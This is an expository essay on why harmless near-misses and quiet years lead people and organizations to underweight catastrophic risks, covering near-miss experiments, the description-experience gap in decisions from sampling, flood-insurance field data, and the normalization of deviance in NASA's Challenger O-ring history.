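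The evidence that harmless near-misses make people less careful is stronger than the evidence that frightening ones make them more careful. In *Near-miss events, risk messages, and decision making*, Dillon and Tinsley (2015) compared people who read about a harmless near-miss, people who read about one with conspicuous bad effects, and people who read about no near-miss. The first group was less likely to take protective measures than either of the others. Summing up this line of research, Sandman says that people who hear about a "vulnerable" near-miss, one with conspicuous bad effects, are about as likely to take precautions as people who hear about none.

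If Sandman is right, an alarming account of a near-miss does little more than remove the false reassurance, which would often not be enough. In the flood-wall example, a minister who was unsure about both the river and the walls should have raised her estimate of the risk from 1.0% to about 1.65% after one near-miss. A vivid briefing that only returned her to her original level of concern would leave her less worried than the evidence warrants.

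Sandman defines resilient and vulnerable near-misses a little differently from Tinsley and colleagues. He calls a near-miss resilient if good work prevented the accident and vulnerable if "dumb luck" did. A resilient near-miss in his sense can be a good reason to feel safer. The experiments are a harsher test of people's judgement, because luck prevented the accident in both kinds.

Outside an experiment, officials don't receive a single fixed account of a near-miss. In *Near‐Misses and Future Disaster Preparedness*, Dillon, Tinsley and Burns (2014) study how people arrive at one interpretation or the other, and argue that this is critical to what they do afterwards. An agency that has to report its own near-miss can truthfully describe it either way, and has an obvious reason to emphasize how well its staff coped.

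### Alarm that fades, and people who differ

Some near-misses are alarming from the start. On Christmas Day 2009, a man on a flight to Detroit tried to detonate a bomb in his underwear, but it did not explode before other passengers overpowered him. *Evolving Risk Perceptions About Near-Miss Terrorist Events*, also from Dillon's group, uses a field study and two laboratory experiments to track how concern changes after attempted attacks like this. As time passed, people saw a similar attack as less of a risk, partly because they came to think the original attempt had been less close to succeeding. Their concern about terrorism in general faded more slowly than their concern about that kind of attack.

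Some of this decline could be sensible, since months without another attempt are a little evidence that such attempts are rare. But unless an investigation has turned up something new, people have no reason to revise their judgement of how close a bomb came to exploding. A fading sense that the escape was narrow is therefore the clearer sign of a mistake. A government that takes a year to review an attempted attack may find that the people who have to approve its recommendations no longer think the attack nearly worked.

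People also differ in how they tend to read near-misses. In *A Polytomous Item Response Theory Model for Measuring Near-Miss Appraisal*, Cui, Rosoff and John (2017) developed a questionnaire called the Near-Miss Appraisal Scale to measure this tendency. They gave 21 items to 298 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, and kept the ten items that worked best. A person's score indicates whether they lean towards the vulnerable or the resilient reading.

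To check that they were measuring something new, Cui and colleagues compared the scores with existing scales for risk-taking and for locus of control, which is how far people believe they control what happens to them. The scores also predicted how people would respond to a near-miss in a disaster scenario, though this was another hypothetical story. If the tendency carries over to real decisions, the lesson a government takes from a close call may depend partly on who is in charge.

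### Evidence from real hazards

The main weakness of this research is its reliance on hypothetical stories. Nobody's house was at stake, and a sentence about an earlier storm is hard to overlook in a story a few paragraphs long. A family deciding whether to leave before a real hurricane has to weigh the memory of an earlier storm alongside television forecasts, official orders and the sight of neighbours packing their cars.

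This may be why Dow and Cutter found no "cry wolf" effect when Hurricane Fran followed Bertha. Dillon builds on their work and doesn't treat it as a refutation, and both findings can be right. Fran arrived about two months after Bertha, and people who had evacuated may have remembered Bertha as a danger they took seriously. A survey can also miss a change in felt risk that people haven't noticed in themselves. Still, if near-misses reassured people as strongly in real emergencies as in the experiments, the needless evacuation should have had more than the minor influence Dow and Cutter found.

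Other field evidence suggests the opposite. *Freezing-Rain Experience and Household Preparedness* (Cheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes research on what people bought before hurricanes, in which a previous false alarm could reduce preparation for the next storm. It also describes a study of aftershock warnings after the 1989 Loma Prieta earthquake in California. Residents who had come through the earthquake without much damage tended to take this as evidence that later shocks would do them little harm. No experimenter had told them how to interpret their experience.

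*Factors of influence on flood risk perceptions related to Hurricane Dorian* (de Wolf, Robinson and colleagues, 2023) is the closest thing to a field test of the hurricane experiments. The researchers telephoned 871 people in flood-prone parts of Florida in 2019, while forecasters still thought Dorian might strike the state. It never made landfall there. Several months later, the researchers questioned 255 of the same people again.

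Average worry about flooding had fallen from 2.6 to 2.4. The residents' estimates of the yearly chance of a flood and of the repair bill had not changed significantly, and neither had their answers to a separate question about concern. At first sight, this matches what Dillon and Tinsley found with the rover, where people's feelings about the risk changed without a change in their estimate of its probability. Estimates and concern were also far apart in the first survey, where about 80% of residents put the yearly chance of a flood at their home at 1 in 100 or higher, yet 54% thought the chance was too low to be concerned about.

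But the drop in worry is small, and the statistical evidence for it is weak. De Wolf and colleagues tested four measures of perceived risk and found a significant change in one, with a p-value of 0.017. A common correction for running four tests would require a value below 0.0125. A bigger problem is that the first survey took place while a Category 5 hurricane was approaching, when almost anyone would be more worried than usual. Nobody had asked these residents how worried they were before Dorian formed, so they may just have returned to normal, whereas the experiments suggest they would end up less worried than if the hurricane had never come.

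Cheng and colleagues' own survey, of 533 households in five Chinese cities, deals more directly with repeated mild experience. They used the answers to build a statistical model of how experience relates to preparedness. According to the model, a household that has been through freezing rain repeatedly with little disruption has a 75% chance of scoring high on "risk normalization" (roughly, coming to see the hazard as routine). It has only a 12% chance of being well prepared with supplies and plans for a power cut. Households that had suffered severe disruption were more likely to be prepared.

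The survey measured everything at once, and its participants were volunteers, so it cannot prove that mild experiences caused the poor preparation. It is fairly easy to rule out that preparation caused the differences in disruption, because the well-prepared households would then have had little disruption, and Cheng and colleagues found the reverse. It is harder to say whether the unprepared households were making a mistake. A family whose street has kept its electricity through several ice storms may live near a reliable power line and so have less reason to stock up.

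Research on farmers is more divided. *Do social influences, awareness, or experience matter?*, a study of agricultural students in Ireland, reviews earlier work on close calls with farm machinery and other hazards. It reports that some studies found farmers more cautious after a near-miss, while others found them less worried about serious injury and more confident that they could control the danger. It cites three of the same studies for both conclusions, so the individual findings may be mixed as well. A farmer who pulls a sleeve free of a machine has seen what would have happened, and so might more naturally take the near-miss as a sign of vulnerability than someone who hears that a hurricane turned away.

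### Why a close call reassures people

Dillon and Tinsley considered in 2008 whether being reassured by a near-miss is simply a reasonable response to new evidence. The participants' stated probabilities count against this, though only moderately. Sandman defends the reassurance when people don't know how many near-misses occur for each accident, as with the worker and the tank. His defense doesn't apply to the participants in the rover study, who had data on failures. Where good data exist, a few lucky years should hardly change the estimate, so they are a poor reason to give up flood insurance.

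Sandman also points out that near-misses can mislead people in the other direction. Safety professionals are prone to a version of the gambler's fallacy in which they take a series of near-misses to mean that an accident is "overdue". If the events are independent, the next one is no more likely to end badly than the last. The professionals may still be right to worry, because the near-misses show a high rate of trouble.

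Outcome bias explains the ratings of Chris well. It can explain the rover and hurricane results only if people who think that taking the risk was a good decision last time then decide to take it again. That is plausible, but outcome bias still doesn't explain why a flattened car next door would change anyone's mind, since the homeowner's own outcome was just as good.

Dillon's more recent view is that near-misses, through what people remember, change their sense of the danger or its consequences but not their judgement of its likelihood. The flattened car fits this view because it makes it easier to picture a storm hurting someone. The Florida survey fits it less well. If Dorian had made floods seem less harmful, residents might have lowered their estimates of the repair bill, but the average estimate did not fall significantly. Perhaps near-misses change how bad a flood feels, but that feeling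 does not affect people's estimates of its damage or probability.

Optimism is another possible explanation. In Dillon and Tinsley's 2015 experiments, people who had read about a harmless near-miss scored higher on general optimism, and this statistically accounted for some of their reluctance to protect themselves. The researchers did not manipulate optimism separately, however, so the near-miss could have changed optimism and behaviour independently. The type of near-miss made no difference to people's willingness to take risks in these experiments, but in Florida average risk aversion fell from 3.9 to 2.8 between the two surveys. That result was much clearer than the fall in worry, though here too the approaching hurricane had probably made people unusually cautious at first.

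Samuel Kirshner, who is not part of the Georgetown group, proposes that people neglect the base rate, or how often such things go wrong in general. In the four studies of *Construal level theory and risky decision making following near‐miss events* (2021), Kirshner varied or measured how abstractly people were thinking. People who thought in concrete terms gave more weight to the details of the case and less to the base rate. They rated a manager responsible for a near-miss more favourably than people who thought abstractly, and in a study of natural disasters, Kirshner found evidence that neglect of the base rate was the reason. The studies mainly compare ways of thinking about a near-miss, so they extend the Georgetown findings more than they repeat them.

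Kirshner's studies draw on construal level theory, which holds that people think more abstractly about things that are distant in time, space or other respects. *Effects of Psychological Distance on Mental Abstraction*, a later project in which many laboratories ran four tests of the theory, found little support for it, and one of the estimated effects was almost exactly zero. This mostly casts doubt on Kirshner's fourth study, which relied on how long ago a near-miss had happened. People might still neglect base rates after a near-miss even if distance does not affect how abstractly they think.

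If officials relax after a near-miss because they neglect the base rate, a briefing that states it should help. If they relax because the near-miss makes the situation feel less dangerous, they may do so even when they know the base rate. The evacuation study supports the second explanation, because the near-miss information still had an effect when the researchers varied the stated chance of damage. Dillon and her co-authors therefore suggested in 2011 that people may need explicit training to counteract their gut feelings.

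## Why rare events learned from experience lose weight

Most years pass without a disaster or a close call, and these years can also make people less careful. The evidence comes mostly from laboratory gambles for small sums, in which psychologists compare people who read the odds with people who learn them by trying the gambles. Those who learn by trying tend to choose as if rare outcomes mattered less, a difference researchers call the description-experience gap.

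### Reading the odds and sampling them

In a gamble with stated odds, a participant might choose between an 80% chance of $4 and a certain $3. According to prospect theory, the best-known account of such choices, people give small stated probabilities more weight than they deserve.

In the sampling procedure, the participant sees two unmarked buttons on a screen. Each press shows an outcome drawn at random from a gamble whose odds the participant does not know. In the version used by Hertwig and colleagues, 100 students pressed the buttons as often as they liked without winning or losing money. They then chose one button for a single draw with real money.

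Half the students read the odds, and the other half sampled outcomes instead. Each student faced three of the six problems below, in which a point was worth two cents.

| Option with the better average | Alternative | Chose the better average after reading the odds | Chose the better average after sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% chance of winning 4 | Win 3 for certain | 36% | 88% |
| 20% chance of winning 4 | 25% chance of winning 3 | 64% | 44% |
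| Lose 3 for certain | 10% chance of losing 32 | 64% | 28% |
| Lose 3 for certain | 80% chance of losing 4 | 28% | 56% |
| 10% chance of winning 32 | Win 3 for certain | 48% | 20% |
| 2.5% chance of winning 32 | 25% chance of winning 3 | 64% | 12% |

The third problem is the most like a decision about a catastrophe, because losing 3 points for certain resembles paying for flood walls, and a 10% chance of losing 32 resembles going without them. Only 36% of the students who read the odds took the gamble, compared with 72% of those who sampled. In the fifth problem, where the rare outcome was a large prize, the students who sampled were less willing to gamble, so sampling did not simply make people bolder. All six differences fit the idea that the students who sampled gave rare outcomes less weight, although the difference in the second problem was small enough to be chance.

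Hertwig and colleagues counted any outcome with a probability of 20% or less as rare, a cut-off they called somewhat arbitrary. It would include a river flooding one year in five, which ministers would not consider a rare danger.

### How large the gap is

*A Meta-Analytic Review of Two Modes of Learning and the Description-Experience Gap* (Wulff, Mergenthaler-Canseco and Hertwig, 2018) pooled more than 70,000 choices by more than 6,000 people. The share of choices that went against the rare outcome differed by 9.7 percentage points on average between people who sampled outcomes and people who read the odds. The difference was 13.4 points when the measure was choices that departed from the predictions of prospect theory.

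The gap was about 20 points when one option was certain, as in the third problem above, but only about 7.5 points when both options were risky. Wulff and colleagues suggest that when both options contain rare outcomes, people may underweight the rare outcomes in both, so the errors partly cancel out.

Officials seldom have an option with a certain outcome. A minister deciding whether to pay for flood walls is choosing between a smaller and a larger risk of flooding, so the 20-point figure probably overstates how much experience would sway her. But when one option was certain, the gap grew as the rare outcome became rarer, and most catastrophes are much rarer than any outcome in the table.

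### Too few draws

The simplest explanation for the gap is that people who sample see too few outcomes. The students in Hertwig's study typically pressed the buttons 15 times per problem, or about seven times per button.

Suppose a gamble has a 10% chance of a large loss and many people each try it ten times. About 35% of them will see no loss, 39% will see one, and 26% will see two or more. The average is one loss per person, but more people see too few losses than too many, and the 35% who see none have no reason to suspect that a loss is possible.

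The students' choices depended on the outcomes they had seen. In the problem with the 32-point loss, all 12 students who saw the loss less often than its probability implied took the gamble, compared with six of the 13 who saw it at least as often as expected. Wulff and colleagues found that, across all the studies in which people decided how long to sample, participants missed at least one possible outcome in 36% of trials.

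People mostly chose sensibly given what they had seen. Those who had missed an outcome typically picked the button with the better average in their own sample 89% of the time, while people who read the odds typically picked the better option only 55% of the time. This is partly because a small sample exaggerates the difference between two options, which makes the choice seem easier than it is. The same effect may also explain why people stop sampling so soon.

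Erev, in *On the description-experience gap, and human reaction to dynamic systems*, gives a rule for when a sample is too small. If an event has probability p, most samples of k draws will not contain it as long as

(1 − p)ᵏ > 0.5

If an event has a 5% chance of occurring on each draw, a sample of 13 draws or fewer will more likely than not contain no instance of it. For an epidemic as deadly as COVID-19, the same is true of any period up to 89 years, so a health minister's whole life is probably too small a sample.

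A longer record helps only if people use it. Erev hypothesizes that people rely on a few past experiences even when they have many to draw on, and models built on this idea have done best in a series of competitions to predict people's choices. A minister with a century of river measurements might still judge the flood risk by the last few spring seasons.

### Recent outcomes

The few experiences that people rely on could be the latest ones. When Hertwig and colleagues split each student's sample in half, the second half predicted 75% of the final choices and the first half 59%. Giving more weight to recent outcomes, called recency, would lead people to underweight rare events even in a long sample, because the last few outcomes are unlikely to include one.

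Later results were mixed. Of the 21 that Wulff and colleagues reviewed, ten showed that recent outcomes counted for more, nine showed no effect of order, and two showed that early outcomes counted for more. In the pooled data, the recency effect appeared only when people chose when to stop sampling, not when the experimenter fixed the number of draws. This may be because people stop once a run of outcomes convinces them, so the last few outcomes agree with their choice even if they haven't forgotten the earlier ones.

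Students in these experiments chose when to stop observing, but officials don't decide how many years of weather they observe. The experiments are therefore weaker evidence than they first appear that officials give more weight to recent events. However, an official who waits for a quiet spell before proposing to cut the flood budget is in much the same position as the students.

Erev reports that when people choose repeatedly and see the result each time, their response to a rare loss is weakest about three rounds afterwards and strongest 11 to 16 rounds afterwards. Simple recency does not explain this pattern. *LLM Agents Display Human Biases but Exhibit Distinct Learning Patterns* (2025) describes the same pattern, with a peak at around 12 to 15 rounds, and lists the underweighting of rare events among the most robust findings in this field.

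Erev's explanation is that people look for past situations that resemble the present one. In a gamble with a 10% chance of losing 10 points and a 90% chance of gaining 1, a player who reaches the 64th round will have been through about 44 earlier situations in which the last three rounds all brought gains. If the latest round brought a loss, only about five earlier situations will look the same, and such a small sample will probably understate the danger. It isn't clear how this would apply to floods, because a laboratory round takes a few seconds and nobody lives long enough to experience 64 rounds of a 50-year flood.

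### When the sample is accurate

Researchers have tried to remove sampling error, for example by requiring 100 draws or by arranging the outcomes to match the true odds. In the studies of this kind that Wulff and colleagues collected, an average gap of 14.8 points remained, with individual results ranging from 3.5 to 26.1. Wulff and colleagues also examined trials in which people happened to see the outcomes at nearly their true frequencies. They had enough data for six problems and found a gap in five.

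*An inquiry into the nature and causes of the Description-Experience gap* (Cubitt, Kopsacheilis and Starmer, 2022) reports an experiment designed to separate the causes. In it, 198 people chose between a certain payment and a card from a virtual deck of two colours, each colour standing for a sum of money. Some read the percentages of each colour. Others turned over all 40 cards one at a time, with a record on the screen and a message that they had seen the whole deck. A third group turned over the same cards without a record, and a fourth had the record but not the message. The last group saw only 18 cards, too few to reflect the true percentages exactly.

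The overall gap was 9.35 points, close to the average in the meta-analysis. Memory, uncertainty about the deck and the format of the information all widened it slightly. But only sampling error, where the rare colour came up less often than it should have, had a statistically significant effect by itself.

Cubitt and colleagues then fitted a model to estimate how much weight people gave each probability, after allowing for how much they valued extra money. In its estimates, people who had seen accurate samples gave rare events too much weight, as did those who had read the percentages.

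This result and that of Hertwig and colleagues can both hold, though they seem opposite. Suppose an event has a true probability of 10%, and a woman who has seen it once in 20 draws acts as if its probability were 8%. She gives the event too much weight relative to the 5% in her sample, but too little relative to the true 10%. Hertwig and colleagues measured weights against the true probabilities, including for people whose samples had misled them. Cubitt and colleagues found overweighting among people whose samples were accurate.

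Cubitt and colleagues' results also suggest that people may overweight rare events after experience, but less than after reading the odds. This would leave a gap between the two even if nobody underweighted rare events. Among analyses that fit models of this weighting, Wulff and colleagues counted 12 that found underweighting in decisions from experience, 14 that found overweighting, and a few in between.

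Sampling error is probably the main cause of the gap, but Cubitt and colleagues' experiment is too small to rule out other causes. Each group had only about 40 people. The difference between those who saw the whole deck without a record and those who read the percentages was slightly larger than the usual gap, but it was not statistically significant. Participants also could not lose money, so the rare bad outcome was not winning £16.

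Klingebiel and Zhu (2023), in *Sample decisions with description and experience*, also separate the way people receive information from the information itself. *The Experience-Experience Gap*, a 2025 study, suggests that the deciding factor is whether people get to know the full range of outcomes and how often each occurs. Participants who had to learn by choosing repeatedly among options lost or reversed the usual preference for rare large gains over rare large losses, though that analysis was exploratory. If it is right, a minister who closely studied a long flood record might weigh floods much as if she had read the odds, even though she was learning from past events.

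### Expecting an event and choosing as if it will not happen

People can also overestimate the probability of a rare event and still choose as if it will not happen. In Barron and Yechiam (2009), *The coexistence of overestimation and underweighting of rare events*, 24 students chose 100 times between two buttons. One always took away 3 points, and the other took away 20 points 15% of the time and nothing otherwise, so the average loss was the same. In the second half, they also estimated the chance that the risky button would take away points in the next round.

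The students' average estimate of the chance of a loss was 27%. If that had been right, the risky button would have lost them 5.4 points on average, nearly twice as many as the safe one. Yet they pressed it 80% of the time. Fifteen of the 24 students both overestimated the chance of the loss and gave it too little weight in their choices. Barron and Yechiam found the same pattern when the rare event was a prize. Students overestimated the chance of winning but mostly avoided the button that offered it, so a dislike of losses cannot be the whole explanation.

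Szollosi, Liang and Konstantinidis (2019), in *Simultaneous Underweighting and Overestimation of Rare Events*, argue that this is less paradoxical than it seems. They found that people's choices fit their beliefs, but the beliefs were wrong because people saw patterns that were not there. For example, a student who thinks she can tell when a loss is coming might be certain of a loss in 27 rounds out of 100 and certain of safety in the other 73. Her average estimate of the chance of a loss is 27%, and she presses the risky button 73% of the time, which is consistent with her beliefs. Both numbers are close to what Barron and Yechiam observed.

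Some of the overestimation may also come from careless answers. In the experiments in *The impact of descriptions and incentives on the simultaneous underweighting and overestimation*, the split between estimates and choices persisted even when people had accurate descriptions of how often the rare event occurred, but it weakened when researchers paid them for accurate estimates.

Imagined patterns could explain some official behaviour that otherwise looks inconsistent. A minister who takes "50-year flood" as a timetable may accept the hydrologists' 2% figure and still believe the next flood will not come during her term. To find out, her advisers would have to ask both how often she thinks floods occur and how likely she thinks one is this year.

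### A forecast and quiet years together

Officials usually have both a forecast of a disaster and their own experience of years without one. *The Exploring Mind*, from the Max Planck Institute for Human Development, distinguishes four states of knowledge about a risk, in which a person has a description of it, experience of it, both or neither. Most experiments on the gap between description and experience compare people who have only one of the two, so experiments that give people both are especially relevant to government.

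Stated odds can lose their influence very quickly. In an experiment that Erev describes, people who knew the odds from the start chose repeatedly between losing 1 for certain and a 5% chance of losing 20. They took the gamble 49% of the time before they saw any results, and 65% of the time after five rounds of results. Five rounds at those odds have a 77% chance of containing no loss, so most people had seen only what they could have predicted. Erev describes such people as behaving as if they believe that "it won't happen to me".

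Barron, Leider and Stack (2008), in *The effect of safe experience on a warnings' impact*, come closest to the official's position. Students chose 100 times between a button that paid 10 cents and one that paid 13 cents but had a 1 in 1,000 chance of costing $15. One group read a warning with these odds before starting. The other read it after 50 rounds and was told that the odds had been the same from the beginning. In the second experiment, everyone saw the results of both buttons, so both groups had the same information by the halfway point. In the remaining 50 rounds, students warned early took the risk 53% of the time, and those warned late took it 80% of the time. When the researchers delayed any loss until the end of the session, so that nobody could see one earlier, the figures were 46% and 71%.

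The students should have learned almost nothing from fifty safe rounds. With a 1 in 1,000 risk per round, there is a 95% chance of fifty safe rounds in a row, and the warning stated the exact odds. The risky button paid slightly more on average, so the students warned late may have made the better choice, but the timing of the warning should not have mattered. Barron and colleagues attribute 10% to 30% of the difference to habit, since people tended to repeat their earlier choices, and the rest to students giving the late warning less weight.

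They also cite cisapride, a heartburn drug that received a strong safety warning in the United States in 1995. Use among first-time patients fell by 17%, while use among repeat patients rose by 2%. This is weaker evidence, because people who have already taken a drug without harm have learned something about how their own bodies respond to it. A minister who learns after ten years without a flood that the river is more dangerous than anyone thought has less reason to discount the warning, because ten years without a flood were likely whether or not the warning is right.

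The effect of timing is not well established. Harvey, of University College London, and co-authors expected warnings to reduce risk-taking, but less so after longer experience. In their experiment, warnings increased risk-taking, and the amount of earlier experience made no difference. A warning might increase risk-taking by drawing attention to a tempting option, or by stating a smaller risk than people had imagined. These results contrast with those of Barron and colleagues, so an early forecast may not always work.

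Repeatedly showing people the facts may not help either. In *Super-underweighting of rare events with repeated descriptive summaries*, Yechiam, Rakow and Newell (2015) gave 89 students a choice between two areas of a screen, each with 130 buttons. In the risky area, a press cost a penny but had a 1 in 200 chance of costing £2. In the safe area, a press nearly always cost two pence. The odds stayed on the screen throughout. After every second choice, some students also saw a summary of what all 130 buttons in each area had just produced.

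Students who saw the summaries chose the risky area 34% more often than students who did not. When the risky area had frequent small losses, the summaries made almost no difference. About half of the summaries would have shown no large loss, and most of the others one or two among 130. Yechiam and colleagues suggest that people judge by how often an option turns out well and pay too little attention to how bad it can be. A government's annual report on its dams could have the same effect if it listed several hundred dams and no failures, even with the true risk stated on the first page.

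### Concern after real disasters

If rare events lose weight as ordinary experience accumulates, we would expect people to take precautions after a disaster and gradually abandon them. In a 2014 paper, the economist Justin Gallagher found this pattern in US flood insurance. The number of policies in a community jumped in the year after a flood, then fell steadily, returning to its earlier level within about a decade. Policies also increased in communities that had not flooded but shared a television market with one that had, though only by about a third as much.

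A flood gives residents some information about the risk, so part of the jump in insurance sales may be reasonable. The decline is harder to justify, because a few dry years are weak evidence and the old flood remains in the record. Gallagher concluded that people behaved as if they learned sensibly from floods but had forgotten older ones or never known about them. It is impossible to tell from insurance sales whether people have forgotten a flood or remember it but no longer feel threatened. New residents may also account for part of the decline.

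A disaster can immediately lower concern. Barron and Yechiam describe housing market research that found people were willing to pay less to reduce the chance of damage to their homes after the Loma Prieta earthquake. They caution that the earthquake may have corrected fears that were exaggerated to begin with.

Outside the laboratory, people can also become more cautious after a rare event while judging another one less likely. In 2002 Barron and Yechiam surveyed 85 Israeli students about a period of almost two years in which suicide bombers had attacked on 71 days. One group rated their own caution on a scale from 1 to 5, averaging 3.56 for the day after a fatal attack and 2.58 for the day after no attack. Another group rated the chance of an attack, averaging 2.21 for the day after a fatal attack and 3.52 for the day after a day without one.

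In fact, an attack was nearly twice as likely on the day after another attack, though the evidence for this pattern was marginal. So the students' caution fitted the record better than their beliefs did. They were describing their behaviour from memory, however, and may have remembered it as more consistent than it was. Still, an official who lowers their estimate of a risk soon after a disaster may still be taking precautions against it.

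### From small gambles to one catastrophe

The arithmetic of small samples is the part of this research that applies most directly to officials, because it does not depend on who is choosing or what is at stake. A minister with ten years in office has fewer observations than the 15 that students in Hertwig's study typically collected, and the event she has to judge is usually much rarer than theirs.

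Many of the students who never experienced a rare loss didn't know one was possible, so their choices exaggerate how far an official who knows from a briefing that a catastrophe is possible would discount it. Experiments that combine stated odds with experience are a better guide, and they also find that rounds without the rare loss reduce the influence of the odds. But their participants were mostly students who spent less than an hour on the task, and the largest possible loss was about $15.

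Higher stakes might make people more careful. In one of the experiments that Wulff and colleagues reviewed, multiplying the payoffs by ten led people to sample about three times as much, though a gap of about 13 points remained. Officials cannot observe more years of a river at will, but they can ask for older records or evidence from other rivers. Whether they do depends on the agencies around them, which these experiments did not examine.

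A catastrophe may happen only once, but the decision to guard against it comes up in every annual budget, and in nearly every year the official who spends less gets the better result. Without the flood walls in the earlier example, the city would still stay dry nine years out of ten, and each dry year would look like money saved. The students who pressed the 13-cent button had a similar experience.

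Unlike officials facing a catastrophe, players who underweight a small loss suffer it repeatedly and can adjust. In Barron and Yechiam's first experiment, students pressed the risky button 77% of the time after a harmless round but only 56% of the time after losing 20 points, and they had about 15 more losses to learn from. An official who underweights a catastrophe will probably leave office without suffering the consequences, and if the catastrophe does happen, it will be too late to build protective walls.

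## How organizations come to accept warning signs

An organization may take a danger seriously even when one of its officials discounts it, because it has written standards, formal reviews, and records that go back further than anyone's term in office. NASA had all of these and still lost the space shuttles Challenger in 1986 and Columbia in 2003, each with seven people on board, because of faults its engineers had been recording for years.

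The best-known explanation is the normalization of deviance, which Diane Vaughan set out in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996). After the loss of Columbia in 2003, Vaughan traced both accidents to the same process in *System Effects*. It starts when equipment behaves in a way its designers did not expect. Engineers study the problem, managers formally accept the risk, and the shuttle flies and returns safely. When the problem comes back, reviewers compare the new damage with damage they have already accepted instead of with the original design, which allowed for none. Slightly worse damage can therefore pass each review, and once a shuttle has survived it, the next reviewers regard it as normal.

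### The O-rings, flight by flight

The shuttle took off with the help of two solid-fuel boosters. Each was a stack of steel segments, with two rubber O-rings in each joint to keep the burning gas inside. The primary ring was supposed to seal the joint, and the secondary ring was a backup. According to the Rogers Commission's *Report of the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident* (1986), neither NASA nor Morton Thiokol, which built the boosters, expected hot gas to touch the rings.

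The first sign of trouble came in 1977, four years before the first flight, when Thiokol filled a booster casing with water at high pressure and found that the joints opened when they should have closed. Its engineers did not think this would matter much, but Leon Ray, an engineer at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center, which managed the boosters, wrote that leaving the design unchanged was "unacceptable". The boosters eventually got larger rings and thicker shims, but the basic joint stayed the same. The table shows the most important damage after that, but not the damage on several other flights.

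| Launch | What engineers found afterwards | What NASA and Thiokol did about it |
|---|---|---|
| November 1981 | Gas had burned 0.053 inches into a primary ring | Nobody reported it at the top-level review for the next flight |
| February 1984 | Burns on two primary rings, in different joints | Thiokol calculated that burns could not get deeper than 0.090 inches, and NASA kept flying |
| January 1985 | Gas had passed primary rings, and heat had reached a secondary ring for the first time | Thiokol judged the condition undesirable but acceptable |
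| April 1985 | A primary ring near the nozzle had never sealed and had lost 0.171 inches, and its backup had lost 0.032 inches | Marshall imposed a launch constraint, then waived it for every later flight |
| October 1985 | A burn near the nozzle, and gas past two primary rings between segments | Nobody mentioned it at the top-level review for the next flight |

In 1984, reviewers expressed the damage as a number they could compare future damage with. In a Thiokol laboratory test, a ring had still sealed with 0.095 inches missing, only about 5% more than the supposed maximum of 0.090. NASA headquarters approved the next flight on this basis.

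The burn of April 1985 was nearly twice the calculated maximum. Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the booster project at Marshall, told the Rogers Commission that the calculation applied only if the primary ring had sealed. He blamed a leak test too weak to reveal a bad ring, and NASA tested later nozzle joints at higher pressure. Sally Ride, an astronaut on the commission, suggested to him that if the analysis had failed for the nozzle joint, NASA should also have doubted its analysis of the joints between segments.

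Technicians carried out the stronger test by forcing air between the two rings, but at higher pressures the air blew holes in the putty that protected them, which let jets of hot gas through. As NASA raised the test pressure in the nozzle joints from 50 to 100 and then 200 pounds per square inch, the share of flights with damage there rose from 12% to 56% and then 88%. Thiokol and NASA knew about this effect but wanted to be sure the rings would seal.

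Vaughan describes how this history looked to people at the time. When a flight with little or no damage followed a damaged one, the engineers seemed to have solved the problem. Some of the worst damage followed circumstances so unusual that nobody expected them to recur. Eventually damage became so common that it seemed to show the boosters were working as predicted. The depth of the burns probably also helped to hide the danger. The first burn, in 1981, remained the deepest that inspectors ever found on a primary ring between segments, so every later burn they found there was no deeper than one a shuttle had already survived.

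The January 1985 damage came after the coldest launch up to that time, when the joints were at 53°F. Thiokol then tested how well the rings followed the metal when a joint opened. At 100°F a ring stayed in contact. At 75°F it lost contact for 2.4 seconds, and at 50°F it had not regained contact after ten minutes.

On the night of 27 January 1986, with freezing weather forecast for Challenger's launch, managers looked at the temperatures of earlier flights with damage. These ranged from 53°F to 75°F and showed no pattern. The Rogers Commission later added the flights without damage. The joints between segments were damaged on all four flights at 63°F or below, but on only three of the 20 flights at 66°F or above. If temperature made no difference, the chance that all four cold flights would be among the seven with damage is about 0.3%. The cold flights all came after NASA had begun testing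 these joints at higher pressure, which might also explain the damage. But even among the 15 flights since that change, the chance is only about 1%.

Challenger launched the next morning with its booster joints at about 31°F. Hot gas leaked past the O-rings in one joint, and the shuttle broke apart 73 seconds after liftoff.

### Did anyone have to act in bad faith?

The Rogers Commission concluded that the people who made the final decision to launch Challenger did not know the recent history of the O-rings, and probably would not have launched if they had known all the facts. According to *Power to Explore*, NASA's history of the Marshall center, the commission also found that lower-level managers at Marshall and Thiokol knew or should have known that the joints were hazardous, and failed to warn senior officials or act promptly. Many people took this to mean that managers under schedule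 pressure had knowingly gambled with the crew's lives.

Vaughan's book rejects that story, according to a summary by Psych Safety, a website on safety at work. She found that no one broke the rules or gambled with lives they understood to be at risk. Managers put each problem through the required reviews. Vaughan explains that following every procedure convinced them they had done everything possible to make the flight safe.

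Vaughan's best evidence that NASA managers did not always put the schedule first is that they stopped flights for other faults. They halted flights to repair a cracked fuel duct in the main engine, for example, because it was a clear threat to the shuttle. In her account, schedule pressure worked less directly. NASA needed to meet deadlines to secure its annual funding from Congress, so ambiguous problems that the shuttle seemed to tolerate did not get the time or money for a thorough analysis. Without that analysis, nobody could show that the problems were serious.

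Warnings also grew weaker as they moved up the hierarchy, an effect Vaughan calls structural secrecy. In February 1985, Thiokol gave Marshall its most detailed analysis yet of the O-ring damage and mentioned that cold made the damage more likely. Less than two weeks later, officials at the top-level review heard only that the damage was acceptable because of "limited exposure time and redundancy". NASA had formally stopped counting on that redundancy in December 1982, after tests showed that the backup ring might not seal once the joint had opened. Several managers still believed the ring would nearly always seal.

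Some of the record fits the book's conclusions less well. NASA's rules required Marshall to report launch constraints to the next level of management, but the Rogers Commission found that it apparently never did. Vaughan writes that everyone at the agency knew about the O-ring problem, but NASA's chief engineer told the commission that he would have insisted on a design change if he had known in 1982 that the seal had no reliable backup.

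By the summer of 1985, some engineers no longer considered the damage acceptable. Roger Boisjoly of Thiokol warned his superiors in July that if a joint between segments failed in the same way as the nozzle joint, it would be a "jump ball" whether the segment joint held. His colleague Robert Ebeling thought the company should stop shipping motors until it fixed the problem, but admitted he had not told the right people. In December, at Marshall's request, Thiokol asked NASA to take the unsolved problem off its tracking list. Brian Russell, the Thiokol manager who had proposed this, told the commission he had done so because he was asked to.

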